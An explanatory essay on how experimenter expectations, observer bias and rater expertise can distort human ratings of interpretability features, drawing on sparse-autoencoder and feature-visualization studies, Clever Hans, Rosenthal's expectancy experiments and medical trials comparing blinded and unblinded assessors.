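# Experimenter Expectancy and Rater Expertise in Human Evaluations of Interpretability

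## What do people judge when they call a feature interpretable, and where can bias enter?

Interpretability research tries to explain in human terms what goes on inside a neural network. Its methods produce pictures, lists of examples and short descriptions of what an internal part of the network responds to. Whether this material makes sense is partly a matter of human judgment, so researchers show it to people and report their answers as evidence that a method works. The raters may be paid strangers, students of machine learning, or the researchers who built the method.

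Psychologists, doctors and biologists have long worried about measurements of this kind, because a person who expects a result can unintentionally help produce it. Their standard precaution is blinding, which means not telling raters, participants or analysts which method or condition they are dealing with. How much this concern applies to interpretability depends on what the raters look at and what question they answer.

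### What a rater sees

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into long lists of numbers called activations. A unit is a single neuron or channel of the network, and a researcher can record its activation for any input. Many units respond to several unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The researchers therefore looked for features, which are directions in the network's activations that each seem to stand for one concept. A feature may or may not line up with a unit.

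Their tool was a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. An activation vector x becomes approximately

b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

where each d is the direction of one feature, each f(x) is how strongly that feature is active on the input, and b is a constant. Training penalizes activity, so for any one input nearly all the f values are zero.

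Nothing in that training attaches a meaning to a feature. Somebody has to supply one, usually from the top-activating examples, the real inputs on which the feature fires most strongly. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic. One feature, number 31164353 in a set of about 34 million, appears to a reader as snippets of text with orange shading where it is active:

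- "in San Francisco, the Golden Gate bridge was protected at all times"
- "often compared to the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco"
- "going to see the Golden Gate Bridge before sunset"

Most people would write "the Golden Gate Bridge" within seconds as their explanation of the feature. This explanation fits the strongest activations very well. At weaker levels, Templeton and colleagues report, the feature also fires on similar bridges, tourist attractions and other monuments. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critical commentary, objects that the text has nothing to do with the bridge most of the time the feature is active. Both accounts can be true, since strong activations may be a small share of the total. A rater who sees only the top snippets cannot tell whether the explanation fits the weaker activations.

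With image models, a rater may also see a feature visualization, a synthetic image optimized to activate a unit strongly. These images often look odd, and a rater has to be somewhat generous to read a concept into them.

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, define a feature by whether people can discern it in experiments. This definition is practical, but it depends on human judgement, so any bias in that judgement affects what counts as a feature.

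### Three ways to measure, one with a firm right answer

An interpretability rating is a person's score for how clear or meaningful a feature or explanation seems. Bricken and colleagues used an unusually careful rating scale. Their annotator first formed an interpretation of the feature, then gave up to 3 points for confidence in it, up to 5 for how well it fitted the strongly activating words, up to 3 for how well it fitted the words that the feature makes the model more likely to produce, and up to 3 for specificity. A minor item completed the scale, which had a maximum of 14. Every item refers back to the annotator's own interpretation, and there is no independent answer to check it against, so an annotator who settles on a neat but wrong interpretation can still score it highly.

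A prediction task does have an answer key, which is the network's recorded activation. People use an explanation to predict what a unit will respond to, for instance by choosing which of two new images activates it strongly. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026), participants instead saw a feature visualization, nine top-activating images and heatmaps of where the feature fired in them, then clicked where they expected it to fire in a new image. On a scale where chance is 50, the median score was 86 for features of a conventional supervised model and 71 for DINOv2, a newer general-purpose vision model. This study's answer key is an estimate, because it comes from a heatmap method. When the team rescored the same clicks with a second method, every model's score fell by 6 to 14 points, but the models' order stayed broadly the same.

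The same team also asked people to describe features in words and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. DINOv2 had the highest average confidence of the six models, but it came last on the clicking task and on how much people's descriptions agreed. The confidence averages ranged only from 3.38 to 3.68, so their exact order matters little. Still, people felt they understood features that they could not locate very well, and an interpretability rating is probably closer to that feeling than to performance on the clicking task.

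Matching a description to examples falls in between. In *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024), crowdworkers saw the ten images that most activated a neuron and rated from 1 to 5 whether each of four descriptions fitted most of them. For one neuron, the descriptions were "blinds", "grid", "Red and white colored objects" and "monochrome patterns". *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) describes a similar setup with three raters per neuron. A rater can be factually wrong about whether a picture contains blinds, but even a correct answer doesn't establish that "blinds" is the right account of the neuron. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) shows that this procedure measures only recall, the share of the strongly activating inputs that the description covers, so a description as empty as "a picture" would get the top score. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) makes the same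 criticism and proposes instead to correlate the description with the neuron's activations across all inputs.

### One study, stage by stage

*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports a small rating study with four human raters and two language models. The researchers had developed EnergyDPS, which steers an image generator towards pictures that activate a given feature while staying close to natural photographs. They compared it with MACO, which optimizes an image directly, and DiffExplainer, which searches for a text prompt whose generated pictures activate the feature.

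Bias can enter when somebody chooses the features. The team drew 100 at random from those with high activation in the vision model DINOv3, which leaves little room for favouritism. In other studies, selection can matter a great deal. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), crowdworkers rated random neurons at 32.6 out of 100 for interpretability, random SAE features at 52.8, and the thirty features with the largest estimated effect on a biography-classification task at 81.5. Selecting among features raised the score more than switching from neurons to features did.

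Bias can also enter through the instructions, which asked raters to name the most salient concept shared by four images and score its clarity from 1 to 4. This presupposes a shared concept, although raters could give a 1 if they saw none. A score of 4 requires a very clear concept "strongly supported by visually informative images". EnergyDPS aims to produce natural-looking images, while direct optimization often leaves high-frequency artefacts, so the scale partly rewards the quality the team designed its own method to produce. Zhou and colleagues themselves warn that interpretability and realism are different. This bias doesn't require cheating, since people who believe that natural images explain features better will tend to design a scale that reflects that belief, and hiding the method names from raters does not prevent this.

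The team showed each rater a two-by-two grid of images with no method label or feature number. A rater familiar with MACO could probably still recognize its output from the look of the images. If the three grids for one feature came in succession, a concept that was obvious in one could also influence how the rater interpreted the next. The choice of examples can also introduce bias at this stage. Bricken and colleagues sampled from the whole range of activation strengths because a neuron that responds to several unrelated things can seem to respond to only one when raters see only its top examples.

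The scores themselves, averaged over features, came out as follows. The last two columns are calculated from the four individual ones.

| Method | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 | Mean of raters 1–3 | Mean of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 2.77 | 1.97 | 1.02 | 2.31 | 1.92 | 2.02 |
| DiffExplainer | 1.77 | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.31 | 1.95 | 1.79 |
| EnergyDPS | 2.90 | 2.31 | 3.57 | 2.73 | 2.93 | 2.88 |

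All four people and both language models preferred EnergyDPS, but rater 3's scores differed sharply from the others. This person's average of 1.02 for MACO means they gave it the lowest possible mark on at least 98 of the 100 features. They could have read the rubric strictly, disliked artificial-looking images or recognized the method, but we can't tell which from the scores alone.

The choice of which raters to include can also affect the results. The paper's headline human averages (1.92, 1.95 and 2.92) match those of the first three raters to within 0.01, but not those of all four. Including the fourth rater leaves EnergyDPS in first place but reverses the order of the two older methods. The mismatch isn't evidence of motive, because it could also arise if someone added the fourth rater's column late and forgot to include it in the averages.

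Other teams handled exclusion differently. Colin and colleagues set their rules beforehand (enough correct practice trials, every attention check passed, a normal completion time), which reduced about 440 participants to 377. *Plausible Is Not Proven* (2026), a study of explanations for errors in depth estimation, used five raters, including authors. One rater was very fast and gave every item the same confidence, but the analysis kept all five because no exclusion rule covered such behaviour. In *PriorProof* (2026), a study of mathematical proofs, the researcher dropped one of four raters after computing the results with all of them, partly because that rater agreed poorly with the other judges. The paper discloses this, and the rater's median response time of about seven seconds is a fair reason for suspicion, but removing a person for disagreeing is bound to raise the agreement among those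 who remain.

Averaging scores during analysis can hide differences between raters. The gap between EnergyDPS and MACO was 0.13, 0.34, 2.55 and 0.42 points for the four raters, an average of 0.86. Without rater 3, the average is 0.30.

### Expectation, cues and knowledge

Suppose a study like this one finds a gap of 0.3 points in favour of the new method. The gap may be an experimenter expectancy effect, a change in participants' responses caused by what the experimenter expects. For example, a researcher sitting with the participants might look slightly more pleased whenever the new method's images appear. Observer bias is a shift in a rater's scores caused by what that rater expects or hopes to find, and it can occur even when the rater works alone. It is an obvious risk with an author-rater, someone who scores a method and also developed it or is an author of the study.

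Demand characteristics are cues from which participants guess a study's purpose and adjust their answers. A consent form titled "Evaluating our improved visualizations" would be enough to cause this. Colin and colleagues told participants that the study was about how AI "thinks", which gave them little hint of which of six models was expected to win.

Expertise is knowledge that may help a rater see a pattern others miss, and it is not in itself a bias. But the people who know most about feature visualizations often have a stake in one of the methods, and they are also the most likely to recognize a method from its images. Author-raters therefore differ from crowdworkers both in what they know and in what result they hope for, so comparing the two groups does not isolate the effect of expertise.

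### A simple model of the score

It helps to write a single rating as a sum:

score = quality of the item + leniency of the rater + shift (favoured method only) + noise

Quality is the score an unbiased, average rater would give under the same rubric. Leniency is a rater's tendency to score everything high or low, whatever the method. The shift is the extra credit a rater gives the favoured method. It includes the effects of expectancy, observer bias and demand characteristics. Noise is whatever else varies from one rating to the next. Expertise mostly affects the noise and how much of the quality a rater can perceive.

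Take two equally good methods, both worth 3.2 on a five-point scale, and five raters who all add 0.3 points to method A. Leaving the noise aside, their averages are:

| Rater | Leniency | Method A | Method B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.6 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 0.3 |
| 2 | +0.2 | 3.7 | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 0.3 |
| 4 | −0.3 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.3 |
| 5 | −0.5 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 0.3 |

The raters' leniency differs by more than a full point, but this doesn't affect the comparison because each rater scores both methods, so their leniency cancels. If raters 1 and 2 scored only A and the others scored only B, leniency alone would put A ahead by 0.67. The shift affects only one column, so it doesn't cancel, and all five raters prefer A even though the methods are equally good.

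Rating more features does not remove bias; it only narrows the confidence interval around the biased estimate. Suppose the true difference between the two methods is zero, but bias shifts the expected measured difference to 0.3 points. All five raters score both methods on every feature, and the noise in a single rating has a standard deviation of one point. With 10 features, the typical 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.09 to 0.69, so a cautious researcher would report no clear result. The interval runs from 0.18 to 0.42 with 100 features and from 0.26 to 0.34 with 1,000, and both of these exclude the true value of zero.

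Adding features is usually good advice because it reduces random error. Colin and colleagues resampled a pilot of 80 units and found that the standard deviation of a model's overall score fell from 0.029 with 10 units to 0.006 with 60. They were right to use more units, since they had set out to reduce random error.

Adding raters helps more, provided that their shifts differ. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, four people rated 100 features each. Treating those four people as the sample gives a 95% interval of roughly −0.9 to 2.7 points for the EnergyDPS advantage over MACO. This calculation is crude because there are so few raters and one is so extreme, and all four did favor EnergyDPS. But if they favored it for a shared reason unrelated to quality, such as a liking for photographs, a fifth rater with the same liking would not reveal it.

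## How can an experimenter's expectations change what participants do?

In the last example, the liking for photographs came from the raters themselves. An experimenter can also push all the participants the same way, and psychologists have argued for decades about how often this happens and how large the effect is. The best-known early case involves a horse.

### Clever Hans

In 1904 a Berlin horse called Hans was famous for answering questions in arithmetic, spelling and music by tapping a hoof. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, believed he had taught the animal to think. Other people could get correct answers from Hans too, which seemed to rule out a trick. In his book *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes tests that changed one condition at a time.

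Pfungst first varied whether the questioner knew the answer. For the reading test, the horse faced a number card that nobody else present could see. For addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. They also ran each test with a questioner who knew the answer.

| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when the questioner did not |
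|---|---|---|
| Reading a number card | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a written word | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |

Hans evidently needed something from a person who knew the answer. Von Osten thought the horse could hear him silently asking himself the question, and his tests supported this. When he blocked the supposed sound, for example by closing his nose and mouth, Hans failed 19 of 20 tests. When he left the sound a way through, Hans passed all 28. But Pfungst repeated the tests and got correct answers even when he blocked the sound, and even when he didn't think of the question at all. Von Osten had apparently produced the evidence for his own theory without realizing it.

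Pfungst then put large blinders on Hans and had the questioner stand where the horse could hear but not see him. Hans answered 2 of 35 questions correctly when he certainly couldn't see the questioner, and 50 of 56 when he could. Smaller blinders had worked less well in an earlier attempt because Hans kept straining to look around them. Pfungst couldn't decide whether Hans had seen the questioner in 39 of those 108 tests, and Hans got 72% of the undecided ones right. Von Osten counted such cases as "not seen", which would have put Hans's success rate at about 53% when he supposedly couldn't see the questioner.

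The cue was the questioner's posture. After asking a question, people leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began tapping. At the right number they gave a tiny upward jerk of the head, and he stopped. Two observers with stopwatches, one watching the questioner and the other the horse, usually found that the questioner's head moved before Hans stopped, although the timings for von Osten were less consistent because his movements were so slight. Pfungst also gave the cues on purpose. When he asked for 3 plus 4 but stayed bent until the fourteenth tap, Hans tapped 14. Observers who didn't know what to look for never noticed the movements.

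The questioners gave these cues involuntarily, so their honesty was no safeguard. Pfungst could expose the problem because his questions had right answers that he could keep from the questioner. Interpretability ratings have no right answer to withhold, so a researcher who suspects that expectations affect them has to vary the expectations and check whether the ratings change too.

### Neutral faces

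Robert Rosenthal came to this idea through trouble with his own doctoral research. In *Interpersonal expectations*, Rosenthal (1993) recalls asking 108 people to rate how successful or unsuccessful strangers looked in photographs. He then gave each person an experience of success, failure or neither on a supposed intelligence test, and asked for a second set of ratings. He predicted that people who had just succeeded would see more success in others.

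An extra analysis by Rosenthal showed that his groups had differed before he treated them. The first ratings averaged −1.52 in the group about to succeed, −0.86 in the neutral group and −1.02 in the group about to fail. The success group therefore had the most room for the rise his hypothesis predicted. Rosenthal had known in advance which group each person belonged to, and he suspected that his tone or manner had revealed what he expected. Chance in assigning people to groups could also have caused the gap, so he set out to produce an expectancy effect deliberately.

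Rosenthal and Kermit Fode recruited students from an experimental psychology class to act as experimenters, as Holtz (2021) describes in *From Experimenter Bias Effects To the Open Science Movement*. Each student showed participants 20 photographs and collected ratings from −10 (extreme failure) to +10 (extreme success). Earlier raters had given these photographs an average rating of about zero. Rosenthal and Fode told the students that they were replicating a well-established finding, as students do in physics labs, but they told some to expect an average of +5 and others to expect −5.

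Chow (1994), in a critical re-examination titled *The Experimenter's Expectancy Effect*, adds that the two groups of students had matching exam grades and were randomly assigned their expectations. Chow reports that participants' average rating was 4.05 when the student expected +5 and −0.95 when the student expected −5, a five-point gap even though both groups of participants had looked at the same sort of neutral face.

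Of the classic experiments, this one is the closest to rating features, because participants look at an ambiguous image and rate their impression of it. A feature visualization that may or may not show a dog's snout leaves similar room for the experimenter to influence the rating. One difference is that each student expected ratings at a certain level, while a researcher comparing two visualization methods expects one to score higher than the other.

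Rosenthal's group also looked at whether experimenters pass on their own opinions. In ten experiments with the photo task, 161 student experimenters rated the pictures themselves before testing about 900 participants. The correlation between an experimenter's average rating and that of their participants was only about 0.15, so experimenters seem to have passed on their opinions only slightly.

A wish to please the psychologist can't explain the results of the rat experiment, since rats have no such wish. Rosenthal later recounted that twelve students received five rats each. Half of the students heard that their rats came from a strain of good maze-runners, and the other half heard that theirs came from a strain of poor ones. The rats were ordinary animals, assigned at random. The "bright" rats averaged 2.32 correct responses a day, and the "dull" ones averaged 1.54. A later version with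 Skinner boxes, cages in which a rat learns to work a device for food, produced the same pattern.

The result is plausible because rats can respond to gentler or more patient handling. But the five rats that share a handler don't provide independent evidence about the handler's expectations, so the comparison is effectively between two groups of six students. *The experimenter as a source of bias*, a textbook chapter, calls the result too weak by current statistical standards and includes the work among psychology's "zombie" effects, which survive because they make such good stories.

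### Barber's objections

Theodore X. Barber was the most persistent critic at the time. In 1968 he and Maurice Silver reviewed 31 studies that other psychologists had cited as evidence of experimenter bias, and concluded that most had not clearly demonstrated it. Some had tried successive analyses until one gave a significant result. Where a difference did look real, Barber and Silver argued, the student experimenters might have misrecorded answers or invented them. If so, their expectations would have changed the recorded data without changing what participants did.

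Barber's group also failed to replicate the photo experiment, as did several others. In one failed replication, reported in *The experimenter bias effect* (Jacob, 1968), participants' guesses about what their experimenter expected differed between the two conditions, but their ratings of the photographs did not. Some cue apparently reached participants without changing their ratings, so showing that an experimenter leaks a hint is not enough to show that the hint biases the data.

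Rosenthal replied that a non-significant replication doesn't contradict a significant original result, because the difference between the two may be well within chance. According to Holtz, Rosenthal combined the results of the failed replications and argued that they still pointed to an effect, though probably a smaller one than he had first found. For example, suppose five replications each find a shift of 0.3 standard deviations with 20 participants per group. Each has a z-score of about 0.95, far below the usual threshold of 1.96. The combined z-score is the sum of the five divided by √5, or about 2.12, which is above the threshold.

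This pooled result is a good answer to the charge that the effect had vanished, but it doesn't rule out misrecording, because it includes any recording errors in the separate studies.

### The 345 studies

Rosenthal and Rubin (1978), in *Interpersonal expectancy effects*, pooled 345 experiments on whether the expectations of experimenters, teachers and others become self-fulfilling, and sorted them into eight areas. The effect sizes below are values of Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages in standard deviations. Those for each area come from a sample of its studies.

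| Area | Share of results significant in the expected direction | Average effect (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory interviews | 38% | 0.14 |
| Reaction time | 22% | 0.17 |
| Learning and ability | 29% | 0.54 |
| Person perception (includes photo rating) | 27% | 0.55 |
| Inkblot tests | 44% | 0.84 |
| Everyday situations | 40% | 0.88 |
| Psychophysical judgments | 43% | 1.05 |
| Animal learning | 73% | 1.73 |

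If expectations never mattered, about 5% of the results should have been significant by chance, and every area is far above that. But in seven of the eight areas, most results were not significant, which helps explain how both sides could cite so many experiments in their favour. In person perception, the effect was 0.55, which means the average participant whose experimenter expected high ratings would rate higher than roughly 71% of participants whose experimenter expected low ratings.

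The true figure is probably smaller. The typical effect was 0.38 in doctoral dissertations and 0.82 in everything else, and dissertations that find no effect are easier to locate than other unpublished studies that find none. In studies with controls against cheating and recording errors, the typical effect was 0.48, compared with 0.70 across the areas. Barber seems to have been right that selection and sloppy recording inflated the reported effects, but the effect remained in studies that guarded against them.

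Rosenthal and Rubin also calculated that it would take more than 65,000 unpublished studies averaging no effect to make the pooled result barely significant. That figure implies an average z-score of about 1.22 per pooled study, and it depends heavily on the assumption that the missing studies average exactly zero. If the effect did not exist and journals had selected the positive results, the unpublished studies would average below zero. If their average z-score were −0.5, around 730 would be enough. That is still a lot of unpublished experiments, and most psychologists came to accept that the effect exists. Harris and Rosenthal, in *Interpersonal Expectancy Effects and Human Performance Research*, describe its existence as no longer in serious doubt, though Rosenthal was not a neutral judge.

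Chow objected that Rosenthal and Fode's students had not run an experiment, because each collected ratings under only one condition. A real experimenter compares two conditions, and an influence that raises ratings equally in both cancels out, as leniency does. He thought the 345 studies had the same flaw.

Chow therefore had 20 students show 146 raters 48 photographs, half of smiling faces and half of sad ones. He told one group of students to expect an overall average rating of +5, another 0 and the third −5. Average ratings of smiling and sad faces differed by 4.06, 4.21 and 3.33 points in the three groups. The students' expectations had no significant effect on this difference or on the overall average rating.

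The argument about comparisons is sound, but this experiment doesn't test it well. Chow told his students what average to expect and gave them no reason to hope for a wider gap, whereas someone testing a new visualization method does hope for one. Smiling faces also leave less room for influence than neutral ones. His students had little chance to influence anybody, because they read fixed instructions to whole groups and then showed a slide every five seconds.

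Average expectancy effects range from 0.14 to 1.73, so a single general figure would not be very useful, and the effect for SAE features can't be inferred from this table. Harris and Rosenthal observe that the first studies of a new technique usually come from its creators, who expect it to work, and that sceptics only test it later. This observation carries over easily to interpretability, which has many new techniques, because most of the human studies of them come from the teams that built them.

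### Participants who work it out for themselves

Rosenthal's experiments traced the bias to the experimenter. Martin Orne, a psychiatrist and psychologist, focused more on the participants, who are usually trying to make sense of an odd situation. His paper *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (Orne, 1962) opens with a 1908 remark about participants' "cheerful willingness to assist the investigator in every possible way".

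Orne had found that this willingness extended to pointless work. He gave people about 2,000 sheets of additions and told them to keep working, and they went on for hours. They continued even when he then told them to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces. Many had assumed the task had a purpose and tried to serve it, explaining afterwards that it must have been a test of endurance.

Orne called the cues behind such guesses demand characteristics. They can come from the experimenter's manner, the order of the tasks, campus rumours or the equipment in the room. A participant can misread them, or read them correctly and refuse to do what they suggest. Orne suggested describing the procedure to people who would not take part and asking them what they thought the researcher wanted to find. If they can guess, the real participants probably can too. Interpretability researchers could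 do this with little effort by showing a few outsiders the rating screen, with natural-looking pictures beside noisy ones, and asking which method they think is the new one.

Nicholas Coles and colleagues have since pooled experiments in which researchers deliberately told participants different hypotheses. On average, participants' responses shifted towards the hypothesis they had heard by about a fifth of a standard deviation, but the results varied widely, and in some studies responses shifted the other way. It would be a little surprising if an experimenter's unintended hints usually had more effect than stating the hypothesis outright, so this smaller average is another reason to suspect that the older figures are too high. However, the tasks were different, and people may resist an obvious attempt to influence them more than a subtle one.

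A difference of a fifth of a standard deviation is large enough to matter in a rating study. If ratings have a standard deviation of one point, it equals 0.2 points, which is two-thirds of EnergyDPS's lead over MACO when the most extreme rater is excluded.

### Experimenters in priming studies

Two more recent projects address part of Barber's complaint by varying what the experimenters believed and using better measurements than a student's notes. Both concern priming, the idea that brief exposure to words or thoughts changes what people do next without their noticing. In a famous experiment from the 1990s, participants walked more slowly down a corridor after unscrambling sentences containing words linked to old age.

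Stéphane Doyen and colleagues (2012), in *Behavioral Priming*, repeated this experiment with 120 participants, using infrared sensors to time the walk. The old-age words did not affect walking speed. In a second experiment, with 50 participants and ten experimenters, they led half of the experimenters to expect slow walking and half to expect fast walking. The sensors recorded slower walking after the old-age words only among participants whose experimenter expected it. The experimenters' expectations could not have biased the sensors' timing, so if the result holds up, the experimenters must have affected how participants walked. The result is only suggestive because there were just ten experimenters.

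Gilder and Heerey (2018), in *The Role of Experimenter Belief in Social Priming*, separated the influence of the prime from that of the experimenter's belief more fully. In their first experiment, neither participants nor experimenters knew the condition, and the prime had no effect on participants' thinking. They then independently varied the prime each participant received and the prime the experimenter believed that participant had received. Across four experiments, the experimenter's belief changed participants' behaviour, but the actual prime did not. Participants also described their experimenter differently depending on that belief, although they had met only briefly before the task began. Presumably the experimenters had treated participants a little differently depending on how they expected them to act.

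Together with Rosenthal's better-controlled studies, this is good evidence that an experimenter in the room can change what participants do. It is weaker evidence for any particular effect size, and none of these experiments used neural networks.

### When nobody else is in the room

Most crowdworkers who judge features never meet a researcher, so nobody's posture or tone of voice can influence them. Students who take part as a favour to a colleague can be influenced in this way. The researcher's expectations can still reach crowdworkers through the web page they read, and this influence is harder to detect. When several experimenters with different expectations run a study, each pushes participants in a different direction, and an analyst can compare their results. The data allow no such comparison when one researcher writes a single set of instructions, because any bias in them pushes every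 participant the same way.

An experimenter's expectations can influence participants most obviously through the instructions. If the instructions tell participants to name a shared concept, as those used by Zhou and colleagues did, a participant who sees only a blur may decide that they have missed something and write "texture" with moderate confidence. Participants would find it easier to give a low score if the instructions stated that many of the items have no clear meaning.

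Practice items can teach participants the researcher's preferences as well as the task. Colin and colleagues could reasonably use practice trials to screen people because their clicking task had correct answers. But if the practice round of a rating task counts "very clear" as the correct score for a crisp, natural-looking picture, participants who disagree may fail the round and never reach the main study.

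Later feedback can do the same. Crowdworkers know that their pay usually depends on the researcher's approval. If an attention check counts a low rating for an "obviously" meaningful feature as carelessness, workers who honestly doubt the feature soon learn to give higher ratings.

The choice of stimuli may matter most because it determines how much the other influences can affect participants' answers. Rosenthal and Fode chose neutral faces, and weak or ambiguous features probably leave raters just as open to suggestion. Researchers also tend to run pilots. Someone who expects the new method to win may accept a pilot in which it does, but look for confusing items and unclear wording when it doesn't. Participants in the final study will then answer independently, but the researcher will already have adjusted the pictures and questions until a pilot produced the expected result.

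## How much do scores shift when the scorer knows which condition is which?

Observer bias remains a risk when researchers score features themselves, even though they have no participants to influence. Doctors have the same problem when they judge whether a patient in a trial has improved, and medical researchers have measured this bias many times.

### Two assessors for one patient

To measure the shift, a trial can have two assessors judge the same patients, one who knows which treatment each patient received and one who doesn't. A systematic gap between their verdicts then can't come from differences in the patients or the treatment. This design is better than comparing trials that blinded their assessors with trials that did not, because those trials also differ in their patients, their treatments and the care the researchers took.

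In a much-cited trial of treatments for multiple sclerosis, neurologists who knew which patients had received plasma exchange (a procedure that replaces part of the blood) found a significant benefit, while neurologists who didn't know found none. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, warn that this example may be atypical, because the discrepancy appeared at only some time points and for only one of the two experimental treatments. They therefore searched for every trial that used both blinded and unblinded assessors.

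The team obtained usable results from 21 trials with 4,391 patients. Most of the outcomes required judgement, such as whether a wound had healed. The team left out trials in which the "blinded" assessors could plainly see the treatment, for example because an X-ray showed the ceramic material used in the experimental group. The colleagues who graded each trial for subjectivity and possible confounders also worked blind, using copies with the relevant results blanked out.

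### What the numbers mean

The same group later analysed trials that used rating scales and trials that measured the time until an event. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (Page, Higgins and colleagues, 2016) brings together the three results, all of which concern subjective outcomes.

| Type of outcome | Measure of the bias | Average | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
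| Yes or no | Ratio of odds ratios | 0.64 | 0.43 to 0.96 |
| Score on a scale | Difference between standardized effects | −0.23 | −0.40 to −0.06 |
| Time until an event | Ratio of hazard ratios | 0.73 | 0.57 to 0.93 |

An example shows what the figure of 0.64 means. Suppose 100 patients with ulcers get a new dressing and 100 get the usual one. A blinded assessor counts 40 unhealed ulcers in the first group and 50 in the second. The odds of an ulcer not healing are 40/60 with the new dressing and 50/50 with the usual one, so the odds ratio is 0.67. An unblinded assessor judges ten of the 40 unhealed ulcers in the first group to be healed, but otherwise agrees. The odds with the new dressing drop to 30/70, and the odds ratio drops to 0.43. Dividing 0.43 by 0.67 gives 0.64.

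On average, the unblinded assessors' odds ratios were 36% lower than the blinded assessors', which made the treatments look better. In the median trial, changing the verdict on only 3% of patients would have removed the gap. The two kinds of assessor agreed on 78% of patients in the median trial, and most of their disagreements cancelled out.

The unblinded assessors were more generous than the blinded assessors to both groups. They recorded 18% fewer failures among control patients and 35% fewer among patients on the experimental treatment. In the simple model of a rating, the generosity shared by both groups is leniency, and only the extra generosity towards the experimental group is the shift. An author-rater could therefore be biased towards their own method without marking down a rival one.

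For rating scales, Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2013), in *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes*, pooled 16 trials with 2,854 patients. Blinded assessors found an average benefit of 0.34 standard deviations, and unblinded assessors exaggerated this by 0.23, or 68%. The interval for that percentage is very wide, from 14% to 230%. A bias of 0.23 would inflate a large true effect of 0.8 by 29% but would more than double a small one of 0.2.

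The third figure, 0.73, is for hazard ratios, which compare how quickly an event such as a relapse occurs in two groups. It means that if blinded assessors found that a treatment cut the rate of relapse to 80% of the control group's, unblinded assessors would typically put it at about 58%.

Page and colleagues list a few atypical trials separately because their ratio, 1.33, was in the opposite direction. These trials compared a new oral form of a drug for an eye infection with the intravenous form. The interval, 0.98 to 1.82, just includes no bias. But bias follows the assessor's beliefs, which don't always favor the newer treatment, and these doctors may well have trusted the intravenous form more.

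### Agreement is no protection

The gap between unblinded and blinded effect estimates varied widely across the rating-scale trials, from 1.10 standard deviations in favour of the experimental treatment to 0.14 against it. The largest gap came from a trial of fillers for facial wrinkles. The doctors who had given the treatment inspected the patients' faces and found an effect of 1.57 standard deviations, while three investigators who judged photographs without knowing the treatment found 0.47.

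An earlier study reported excellent agreement between people using this wrinkle scale, with an intraclass correlation of 0.87, where 1 is perfect. Hróbjartsson and colleagues use this example to show that good agreement doesn't prevent bias. Two assessors who hope that a filler works can agree closely and both be wrong, and so can two author-raters who believe in the same interpretability method.

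But the unblinded doctors in the wrinkle trial examined living faces while the blinded investigators looked at photographs, so they differed in more than what they knew. The average gap was −0.30 in the ten trials where the two assessors used different procedures, and −0.09 (interval −0.24 to 0.06) in the six where they used the same one. These subgroups are small and their intervals overlap, and the only trial free of every confounder the team checked for had a very uncertain gap of −0.22. Still, the effect of knowledge alone could easily be smaller than the headline figure.

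A 2025 update by Salazar, Moustgaard and colleagues covers 66 trials with 9,451 patients, about three times as many trials as the first analysis. The ratio of odds ratios was 0.71, which puts the estimated average exaggeration at 29%, down from 36%. The exaggeration was larger in trials of non-drug treatments and in industry-funded trials.

### When researchers compare different trials

If unblinded assessors exaggerate this much, unblinded trials should report larger effects than blinded ones. Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, part of a project called MetaBLIND. They selected 142 meta-analyses, covering 1,153 trials in total. Each meta-analysis combined trials on one medical question and included both blinded and unblinded trials.

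One study covered 46 meta-analyses, with 397 trials, of subjective outcomes judged by an observer. The ratio of odds ratios was 1.01 (interval 0.86 to 1.18), so there was no clear exaggeration on average. The most subjective outcomes didn't show more bias than the least subjective, although the estimates were imprecise. Page and colleagues also report a combined ratio of 1.01 for four older studies of this kind, which mixed objective and subjective outcomes. For drug side effects, *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* (2024) reports a ratio of 1.00 across 858 trials.

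Hróbjartsson led the earlier analyses that found substantial bias and was also the senior author of MetaBLIND, so this isn't a dispute between rival camps. The MetaBLIND team had expected to find an effect and were surprised not to.

Confounding could explain the disagreement, but it would have to be unusual, because trials with blinded assessors tend to be better in other ways too. In MetaBLIND, the odds that upcoming treatment assignments had been properly concealed from recruiting staff were three times as high in these trials as in unblinded ones. That difference should make the effects in unblinded trials look even more exaggerated, so it can't explain a ratio near 1.

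Moustgaard and colleagues suggest a confounder that works in the opposite direction. Some trials imitate ordinary medical practice by admitting a broad range of patients and not enforcing the treatment strictly. These trials may be less likely to use blinding, and their treatments may also work less well. Suppose that strict, blinded trials of a drug find an odds ratio of 0.60. In looser, unblinded trials, the drug's true odds ratio is only 0.75, but the assessors' bias multiplies it by 0.80, so these trials also report 0.60. Comparing the two groups would then show no bias, even though every unblinded trial is biased.

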